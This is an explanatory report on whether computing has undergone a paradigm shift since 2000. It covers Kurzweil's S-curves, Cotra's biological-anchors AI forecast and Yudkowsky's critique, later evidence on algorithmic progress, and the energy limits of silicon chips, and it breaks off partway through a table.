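# Whether computing has had a major paradigm shift since 2000, and whether its limits require one

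## What counts as a paradigm shift in computing

A paradigm shift in computing occurs when one basic way of computing, or of turning computation into results, replaces another. The standard example is the change from vacuum tubes to transistors in the 1950s. Experts disagree about whether anything comparable has happened since 2000 and whether the physical and economic limits of today's computers require another shift.

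Much of the disagreement is about what "paradigm shift" means, because the facts each side cites are compatible. A chip designer can point out that nearly every computer sold in 2026, like nearly every one sold in 2000, works by switching silicon transistors on an integrated circuit. An AI researcher can answer that programs on those chips now translate, write and prove theorems by methods that did not exist or did not work in 2000.

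### Three senses of the phrase

A digital computer is essentially a large number of switches, and in one sense a paradigm shift is a change in the device that does the switching. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil mainly used the word "paradigm" this way. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) counted five paradigms: the electromechanical parts of the calculators that processed the 1890 United States census, the relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes) of wartime codebreaking machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one piece of silicon. The last step fits this sense awkwardly, because it changed how manufacturers made and connected transistors, but the switch was still a transistor.

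A paradigm shift can also mean a new way of organising hardware that keeps the same kind of switch. Engineers can set many processors to work at once instead of making one processor faster, or they can build an accelerator, a chip that does one kind of calculation much faster than a general-purpose processor. Kurzweil listed parallel processing and caching (keeping often-used data close to the processor) among the innovations that raise speed per dollar within a paradigm. By his count, a reorganisation of hardware is therefore not a paradigm shift, however large its effect.

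The remaining sense is a change of method, in which programs use the same hardware differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had this sense in mind in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which argues against forecasts based on growing computing power. He expected researchers to reach human-level AI by an approach that "eats computing power in a different way" from the one the forecasters assumed. The phrase "paradigm shift" usually has this meaning in current debate about AI. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists landmarks that are all changes of method rather than new switches: the neural networks of the 1950s, the multi-layer networks of 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer design of 2017, the training on human feedback that led to chatbots in 2022, and the step-by-step reasoning of 2024.

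### Measures, and a worked example

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best known of the measures for comparing a change of device with a change of method. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore expected as many as 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. That meant a doubling every twelve months, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and in 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to every two years. His reasoning was economic from the start, since each component costs less as more of them go onto one circuit.

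Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of parts on a chip. As Kurzweil noted at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), people also use the name for the growth of price-performance, a separate measure of how much computation a buyer gets per unit of money. For AI, computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 times 1.3. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developers use to train it, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it does well on examples.

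Suppose a chip costs $20,000 and performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Its price-performance is 5 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar. A thousand such chips cost $20 million. If they run at full speed for 10 million seconds, a little under four months, the model trained on them has a training compute of 10^25 FLOP. If price-performance doubles every two years, exactly matching Moore's law, it is 32 times higher after ten years, and the same $20 million buys 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

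But a researcher who found a way to train an equally good model with one thirty-second of the operations would have saved the buyer just as much, on the old chips and without the ten-year wait. A change of method can therefore matter as much as a change of device, and a graph of hardware alone may not show it.

### Kurzweil's argument from S-curves

Kurzweil claims that computing keeps growing even as each technology it depends on reaches its limits. He defined a paradigm as a method or approach to solving a problem. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, with growth that is slow at first, then very fast, and then levels off as the method exhausts its potential. Another paradigm then takes over, and the successive S-curves form one continuing exponential. As evidence, he plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed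 per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil gave several reasons to expect a successor each time a paradigm ends. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and as computing becomes more useful, people spend more on improving it. The end of a paradigm also creates what Kurzweil (2006) called "research pressure" to find the next. There are usually many candidates, too. In his symposium talk, he spoke of at least twenty that might replace Moore's law, but conceded that nobody could necessarily tell which would win.

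He also offered a mathematical model. Let V be computing speed per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, so speed grows exponentially as V = V₀e^(abt). If spending on computers also grows exponentially, knowledge accumulates faster still and the growth rate itself rises. The model's weakness is that it treats a as constant, so knowledge converts into speed equally well forever. Nothing in the equations represents a paradigm reaching its limit or another replacing it, so the model assumes a smooth succession of paradigms without explaining it.

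The case that a successor technology will always be ready rests on only four changeovers, in a field that people study precisely because it kept growing. Other technologies have levelled off without a replacement. Airliners, for example, cruise at about the speed they had reached in the 1960s. Progress in computing may also have been less smooth than Kurzweil's chart suggests. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus measured computers by the work they do and found that they had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation. He also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when relays and then tubes came into use.

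Kurzweil made a testable forecast that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and that a sixth paradigm, circuits built in three dimensions, would follow it. He reasoned that chips are flat, whereas the brain gets its power from slow parts that work in parallel throughout a volume. His favourite candidate was the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms, and he calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. He also mentioned three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing. Because this list is so broad, judging the forecast depends a good deal on whether stacking ordinary silicon transistors counts as a new paradigm or as a continuation of the old one.

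Alexander makes much the same argument about AI methods. He thinks new paradigms have let researchers keep gaining from larger scale after older methods stopped turning it into results efficiently. The next paradigm, he thinks, will most likely begin where language models stall, and progress will continue at the same rate. Yudkowsky expects a new method to upset the forecast. Both expect new methods, but they disagree about whether a new method will continue the old trend or depart from it.

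### Kuhn and Dosi

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from the philosophy of science, where Thomas Kuhn made it famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the narrow sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, his paradigm is an exemplary piece of research, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions, that gives later scientists new puzzles, ways to approach them and a standard for judging the answers. Kuhn also used the word for everything a scientific community shares, from theories to instruments, and Margaret Masterman complained in 1970 that he used it in a wide variety of ways. Most research is "normal science", the solving of puzzles within a paradigm. When troublesome results pile up and scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, a crisis begins, and it may end in a revolution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's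 *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* stresses that even then scientists do not give up the old paradigm until they have another to replace it.

The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to engineering in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). A technological paradigm is engineers' shared view of which problems in their field matter, which scientific principles to use, and what counts as an improvement. It steers their work along a "trajectory", a fairly constant direction of progress such as the shrinking of circuits. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, add that a trajectory keeps its direction even when market prices change, and that breaks in it coincide with radical changes in the underlying knowledge. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, call every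 advance along a trajectory "normal" progress, however big or fast, and reserve the term "radical innovation" for a change of paradigm. By that standard, the more than 30,000-fold increase in transistors per chip over thirty years of Moore's law is normal progress.

Kuhn held that rival paradigms in science lack a common measure, but in computing a buyer can compare a vacuum-tube machine with a transistor machine by speed per dollar. Dosi's rule separates the size of a gain from its kind, and judging any particular case requires considering both.

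### Four tests

The four tests below were devised as a set for this report. They apply equally to devices, methods and the way hardware is organised.

1. Which limit had the old method reached? The case for a shift is stronger if the old method had stalled than if it was still improving quickly.
2. What changed in the mechanism? The new method has to work differently. More of the same is not enough.
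3. Did the gain come once, or did it change the rate of growth? Where performance doubles every two years, a single tenfold gain is worth between six and seven years of progress and leaves the later rate as it was. If the doubling time falls from two years to one, the advantage is 32-fold after ten years and keeps growing.
4. Could the old method have matched the new one with modestly more resources? If two or three times the money or electricity would have done, the new method is an improvement. If it would have taken thousands of times as much, it is something more.

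The change from tubes to transistors mostly qualifies as a paradigm shift. A vacuum tube controls a stream of electrons that flows from a heated element across an empty space inside a sealed bulb. Manufacturers made tubes smaller until, as Kurzweil recounted in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), they could not shrink them any further and keep the vacuum. But this limit did not produce the transistor. By Kurzweil's dates, the transistor appeared around 1947, five years before a tube computer predicted Eisenhower's election victory for CBS, and it already had a niche in radio when computer makers adopted it. Research pressure explains the adoption of the transistor better than its invention.

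Transistors clearly work by a different mechanism from vacuum tubes. A transistor controls a current inside a solid piece of semiconductor, and it needs neither a heater nor a vacuum. Dosi and Nelson point out that engineers' priorities changed too, with heat loss becoming less of a concern and miniaturisation becoming far more important.

The evidence on the rate of growth is mixed. Kurzweil's doubling time fell from three years to two around 1950, before many computers used transistors, and it fell again after 1966, as integrated circuits spread. Neither date matches the arrival of discrete transistors. Energy efficiency, measured in computations per kilowatt-hour, grew faster in the tube years and during the changeover to transistors than in the years of discrete transistors that followed. The transistor seems to have brought a jump, and the lasting growth came later, from integrated circuits,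 which nobody could have built out of tubes.

Equitable Growth's *Do “They” Really Say* provides a calculation relevant to the fourth test. An iPhone X with 256 gigabytes of memory contains roughly 2.5 trillion transistors. Using 1957 vacuum tubes instead would have cost 150 trillion of today's dollars, about one and a half times the world's annual product. The tubes would have filled a building 300 metres high and three kilometres long and wide, and drawn 30 times the world's generating capacity. No modest increase in resources closes that gap. But the comparison is between 1957 tubes and a 2017 phone, so it includes sixty years of shrinking transistors as well as the original switch from tubes to transistors. The first transistor computers had far fewer switches, and a tube machine could do the same work at a higher cost in electricity and repairs. Someone who applied the fourth test in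 1957 would have concluded that the old method could still keep up.

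## Yudkowsky's argument that a new paradigm would overturn compute forecasts

Yudkowsky mainly had in mind a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when AI developers would be able to afford the computation to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was about 2050. Yudkowsky's essay followed in December 2021, and the dispute is largely about her allowance for better algorithms.

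### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has several possible answers, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised them in 2022, along with the weight Cotra gave each.

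| Anchor | What the training compute is equated with | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
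| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The horizon is how much experience a model needs, in seconds at human speed, before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode worm. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

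Three trends then make the required computation affordable. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, down to a floor that depends on the anchor. The price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

A rough version of the calculation gives almost the same median. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^11 times higher, or about 38 doublings. If algorithms and prices each contribute a doubling every two and a half years and spending contributes one every two years, compute grows by 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. At that rate, 38 doublings take 29 years, which gives 2049. The full model averages over all the anchors and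 adds the ceilings and a burst of spending that Cotra expected before 2025. It gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision.

A tenfold error in an anchor moves the forecast date by only about two and a half years, even though the anchors look like the strangest part of the model. An error in the growth rate, however, compounds every year.

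### Knowledge sets the hardware requirement

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a series of imagined conversations with forecasters. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In Yudkowsky's view, Moravec was right about the hardware but had no way to date human-level AI, because the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He argues that AI will arrive when the rising amount of available computing power meets the falling amount required, but that forecasters can chart only the available amount.

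Yudkowsky may have been unfair to Moravec. In the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano read Moravec's book as saying that he expected the large effects of AI between 2010 and 2030. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to a passage in which Moravec predicts human equivalence in forty years, or by 2028. With those dates, a forecast based on hardware alone looks much better in 2026 than it does in the essay.

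Yudkowsky also argues against biological comparisons by analogy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, so the brain's computation is no better as a guide. One weakness of the analogy is that AI systems have improved steadily as developers gave them more computation, while no similar relation links their abilities to the brain's wattage.

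Yudkowsky's claim that the required computation will fall is better supported. Researchers look for methods that need less computation, and knowledge rarely disappears, so the lowest known requirement falls over time. In 1960, he suggests, someone with an unlimited computer might have had no better plan than to rerun evolution as a tournament between programs, which would take 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces its errors, cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky expects further cuts of that kind.

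Cotra's model already allowed for algorithmic progress by assuming that the compute needed for training would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this halving time describes steady improvement in one procedure, whereas he expected developers to abandon the procedure. He doubted that anyone would ever train a network with 300 trillion parameters through 10 trillion rounds of gradient descent, even if doing so came to require far less compute.

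Carl Shulman, another commenter who works on AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. He also argued that much of what looks like better knowledge came from hardware, because cheaper computing lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worthwhile to invent methods that need a lot of computation. If so, progress in knowledge, which Yudkowsky says nobody can chart, partly follows the growth in computing power, which can be charted.

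### Three paradigms and two back-tests

Yudkowsky counted three ways of turning computation into AI so far. At first, programmers wrote a program, such as one that played chess by searching through possible moves, and then ran it. Later programs used millions of examples but had no enormous separate training phase. In the current paradigm, developers train a huge network by gradient descent before using it.

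His example of the middle stage is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. A developer today would ask why the team did not use the same computation for one larger model. Yudkowsky explains that in 2007 wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones did not work, so developers had no standard way to use much more computation to get better results.

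He tested Cotra's halving time against this history. If the computation for a fixed result halves every T years, then methods that are t years out of date should need 2^(t/T) times as much. Yudkowsky gave two results without the arithmetic, which is easy to reconstruct:

- In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model built on the transformer of 2017. With a halving time of two years, 2^(2/2) = 2, so a developer limited to pre-2017 methods should have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation.
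- AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind, reached professional level at the board game Go in 2015 and 2016. Nine years at a halving time of three years give 2^(9/3) = 8, and ten years at two and a half give 2^(10/2.5) = 16. The methods of 2006 should therefore have produced a professional-level program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. (A halving time of two years would give 23 to 32 times.)

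Yudkowsky plainly regarded both claims as absurd. They are numerical claims about whether the old method could have matched the new one with modestly more resources, and an experiment can check them.

The Netflix case suggests that the problem goes beyond getting the halving time wrong. If an old method stops improving however much computation it gets, no increase in its budget will let it match the new method, so a halving time cannot describe the gain. Chess figures that Christiano gave in the same comments show that the value of a new method depends on the level of performance being measured. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used. Modern hardware could have won it for well over 1,000 times less, so hardware mattered more at the 1995 standard. Algorithms mattered more at the 2015 standard, because the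 old ones basically cannot reach that level at any scale.

Cotra had anticipated part of this. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), she distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible. Her halving time is based on data about steady improvements. The back-tests span both the rise of deep learning and the arrival of the transformer, so they are a fair objection to anyone who applies the halving time to both kinds of progress, but less fair to Cotra.

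### Why Yudkowsky expects a shift

Yudkowsky expects new methods because they are cheaper and because many people are looking for them. He would expect them even if transistors never reached a physical limit and Moore's law continued forever. He thinks a new paradigm can replace one that still works, and that the old curve then becomes useless for prediction. This differs from Kurzweil's account, in which a paradigm is replaced when it reaches its limits and its successor continues the same curve.

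Yudkowsky and Kurzweil argued about this in person around 2004. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy a computer as powerful as a human brain in 2023, and that Moore's law would then continue at its usual pace for decades. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would not change once machines thousands of times faster than people were doing the research. Kurzweil replied that the faster research was what would keep Moore's law on track.

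A new paradigm may, however, increase the total computation used even if it reduces the amount needed for any fixed result. By Yudkowsky's own description, deep learning used far more computation than earlier methods, but it saved programmers' labour and, above all, removed the need to understand how to solve the problem. As a possible next step, he named improved mixture-of-experts methods, which divide a network into parts and use only some of them for each input. He counted these as deep learning, but thought that even so small a change would upset Cotra's figures if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Mixture-of-experts designs have since become common in large language models without making forecasts based on computation useless.

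Yudkowsky was vague about dates. He thought that if gradient descent produced AI of human level or beyond, it would probably do so before about 2040, because otherwise a more efficient paradigm would have appeared first. He put three question marks after that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) noted that he offered few other numbers, apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

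### Too high, or no bound at all?

Yudkowsky claimed both that Cotra's estimate of the computation needed was too high and that it set no limit. The best objection, which he wrote for his imagined opponents at Open Philanthropy, is that these claims conflict. If Cotra's computation-heavy route would work, her figure is a soft upper limit, and routes that need less computation can only bring the date forward. If it might not work, the first human-level AI might need more computation than she calculated, and nobody can say that her date is predictably too late.

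He conceded that there was "some justice to that" and split his claim in two. The first claim was that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across nearly all mental work) will arrive. The second was that his own view of the field led him to expect it sooner than Cotra did. The concession weakens his argument considerably, because the second claim no longer follows from his criticism of her method and needs separate support, which the essay mostly lacks.

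His opponents also objected that his rule would have made Moravec's 1988 forecast worse. If engineers always find a way that takes less computation than biology, Moravec should have expected human-level AI even before 2010. Yudkowsky gave this objection some weight too, and concluded that the right response in 1988 was "I don't know".

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, defends Cotra's model while accepting most of the criticism. He agrees that Cotra calculates as if developers will build transformative AI by brute trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at the likeliest value, Cotra's model leaves out influences that are sure to matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data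 and the chance of a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience. Karnofsky uses it to judge which dates would be surprising. By 2060 even very wasteful training runs should be affordable, and researchers will have had forty years to solve the other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the probability of its arrival at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

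If the model gives a bound on when AI will arrive, a paradigm that needs less compute would do little to undermine it, because AI would then arrive before the bound. Karnofsky saw no particular reason why a completely different approach should take over within fifteen years. But the bound still depends on the brute-force route, or something close to it, working. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, and he made a guess that can be checked against later models.

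### The guess about "GPT-4"

Yudkowsky suspected that if someone enlarged the exact GPT design to the size Cotra thought human-like and trained it with the gradient descent of 2021, its error would level off not far beyond GPT-3's. He suspected it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 did not yet exist, and he used the name to mean one more modest step.

For a time, the evidence seemed to support this guess. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) collected reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on it by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Even then, the evidence was mixed. SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic's unreleased large model had improved about as much as expected from its scale, and that the company was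 using it to train smaller models that cost less to run.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reported the measurements that bear most directly on the guess. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next small piece of a text, so lower is better. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5's base model and 0.91 for GPT-4's. The newest base models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the probability a model typically gave to the correct next piece rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

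Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that most of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 came in 2026, and that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did to models after this first stage of training, including the 2024 change to models that reason step by step. There is still some doubt about the graph because OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces after GPT-4 and the test set is small. But Microsoft measured its own base model at 0.819 on the same data, divided in OpenAI's newer way, so OpenAI is not the only company to have passed GPT-4's level.

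The gap in practical ability is much wider. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a programmer would need for the software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed twelve-hour tasks, 180 times as long. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but even the low end is 75 times GPT-4's figure.

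The guess was wrong as a forecast of where language models would stop. It remains untested as a claim about the exact design and training of 2021, because developers changed the method as they went and nobody has spent the money to enlarge the 2021 design unchanged. Karnofsky's position therefore holds up better than Yudkowsky's, since a bound requires only that some affordable descendant of the old method keep improving. But Yudkowsky was right that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value on OpenAI's graph, as OpenAI concedes. A forecaster could have extended the line without knowing that it would lead to new mathematics.

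### Faster progress without a break

Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred by February 2026. He noted that training runs began growing faster in about 2010 and task lengths in about 2024, but the first change was already in Cotra's data, and he considered the second too small to count.

Cotra's dates were nevertheless too late, and Alexander used a scorecard by John Crox to trace the error. The scorecard covers Cotra's model and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. The two forecasters expected effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6 times a year, but Epoch AI's data showed it grew 10.7 times a year. Spending and prices were close to the forecast. The largest error was in algorithms, which improved by a factor of 3 a year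 instead of about 1.3. Over five years, that compounds to an algorithmic gain of more than 240 times, compared with a forecast of less than 4.

Alexander blames the choice of evidence. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation successive programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and found that the requirement halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because she reasoned that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on general intelligence. Later research found that gains were instead slower on easy tasks such as AlexNet's and faster at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other. In the rough calculation above, growth of 10.7 times a year means 3.4 doublings a year instead of 1.3, so the 38 doublings take eleven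 years. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030.

So the forecast was wrong about the term Yudkowsky had criticized, and in the direction he expected, but the cause was a rate more than twice as fast as even the AlexNet data implied. Alexander credits him with a sound argument that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone replaced it. The first seems to be happening.

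The corrected rate also weakens the back-tests. At a factor of 3 a year, pre-2017 methods would have needed about 9 times GPT-2's computation, and 2006 methods between 20,000 and 59,000 times AlphaGo's. Those numbers no longer seem absurd, although they apply a rate from the 2020s to years when it may have been quite different. They also make it harder to conclude that no paradigm shift has occurred. If "algorithmic progress" includes every improvement in method, a fast average could hide a real shift, and the record would look smooth whether or not one had happened.

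Mark Xu, in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, proposed a mechanism that would keep the performance trend smooth when a new algorithm arrives. In Xu's account, more computation improves each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which returns fall steeply. The old and new algorithms perform about equally well at small scales. The new one matters mainly because its range extends further, so performance keeps rising with computation as before. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment theory, asked why the same relation between computation and performance should hold across very different algorithms, and Xu's account does not explain why it must.

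Alexander's prediction that progress will resume wherever language models stall relies on the same idea, and *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) adds an account of what AI companies would do. He expects no leading company to risk much on an alternative while language models keep improving with scale. If they stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try out proposals they already have. He also thinks a new method would spread faster than the last one. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up their computing, and the data centres for a successor would already exist. This argument is more persuasive about the speed of adoption than about discovery, because a company could test its existing proposals in a few months and find that none of them works.

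### LeCun and Marcus

Two prominent critics of language models think the field needs a different method. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but will not be a language model. His alternative, which he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a network that learns how the world behaves by predicting an abstract description of what it will observe next, instead of the next word. A newsletter, *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation* (2026), describes the latest version, LeWorldModel, which learns from raw pixels in robotics tasks. The design is a real change of mechanism, but robotics tasks cannot show whether it can match language models at the tasks language models do.

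Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and he thinks the combination has already begun. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he argued that much of the recent advance in coding probably came from symbolic tools. These are conventional programs that follow explicit rules, such as the interpreters that run a model's code, the programs that check its answers and the software that directs its work. He concluded that the gains do not prove that larger language models will keep improving on their own. He also objected to reading much into METR's graph, because it covers only software tasks and uses a 50% success threshold, while he sees reliability as the main problem with these systems.

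If Marcus is right, Alexander and Yudkowsky may both have overlooked a shift because it happened in the software around the language model and not inside it. But this can explain only part of the progress, because OpenAI's figures show that the models themselves were improving too. Log-perplexity, which measures a base model's predictions before anyone connects it to tools, fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. METR's task lengths can't show how much of the progress came from the models and how much from the software, because they measure a model and its tools together.

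## How far computing is from its physical and economic limits

Cotra's forecast depends on developers being able to buy more computation every year. Physics sets a minimum on the energy an operation needs, and economics limits how much of the world's income people will spend on chips and electricity. At the present pace, conventional chips will probably reach their physical limit in 15 to 25 years. Spending will become hard to sustain much sooner, around 2030.

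### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. A box holding a single gas molecule, with a partition down the middle, shows why. The molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. To erase the bit, someone has to put the molecule in the left half without knowing where it started. One way is to remove the partition, so the molecule can move through the whole volume V, and then push in a piston from the right until the volume is V/2.

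A single molecule at temperature T in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. If the piston slowly reduces the volume from V to V/2 at constant temperature, the work needed is the integral of (kT/v) dv from V/2 to V, which equals kT ln 2. The molecule's energy does not change, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the heat is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

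The Landauer limit is the minimum heat that any device must release to erase one bit. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. The limit applies only to operations that lose information, so designers of reversible computers hope to avoid it by erasing almost nothing.

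### Energy per operation today

NVIDIA says its 2025 accelerator, Blackwell Ultra, performs 15 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and draws up to 1,400 watts. Dividing the power by the speed gives 9.3 × 10^-14 joules per operation, about 33 million times the Landauer limit.

The next generation, Rubin, is somewhat more efficient, even counting the power used by the whole site. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips that together perform 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations per second in training. That is 7.1 × 10^-14 joules per operation, or 25 million times the limit. Both generations' figures assume peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

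Much of the 25-million-fold gap is unavoidable rather than wasteful, because one operation requires more than erasing a single bit. Even a very efficient circuit has to switch dozens of transistors to multiply two 4-bit numbers.

The circuit also has to be reliable. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion overcomes a barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(-E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, that probability is one half, which makes the stored bit useless. A chip with 200 billion transistors, a tenth of which switch two billion times a second, would have 4 × 10^19 opportunities for error every second. It would make about 170 errors a second with barriers of 40 kT, but only about one a month with barriers of 60 kT, which is 87 times the Landauer limit.

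Moving data takes even more energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu collected typical figures for modern chips in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). An operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Sending one bit across the chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and reading one bit from the main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching two 16-bit numbers from memory therefore takes about a thousand times as much energy as multiplying them. Designers reduce the energy spent on moving data by using each number many times once it is on the chip, but they cannot eliminate it.

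### The efficiency limit of conventional silicon

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become without a paradigm shift. They counted two main uses of energy per operation. Switching transistors takes Q × N, where Q is the energy per switch and N the number of switches. Charging the wires between them takes C × L × N × V², where C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge it stores per volt), L its average length and V the supply voltage. They judged leakage, the current that flows through idle transistors, negligible by comparison. For each quantity, they chose a range that an ideal chip might achieve.

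| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip | Basis or present value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | Now 10^-16 to 10^-13 for a logic gate |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal multiplier has about 300 transistors, a tenth of them active |
| Wire capacitance | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre | Now about 200, with little change since 2007 |
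| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Now about 240 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Now about 0.7 |

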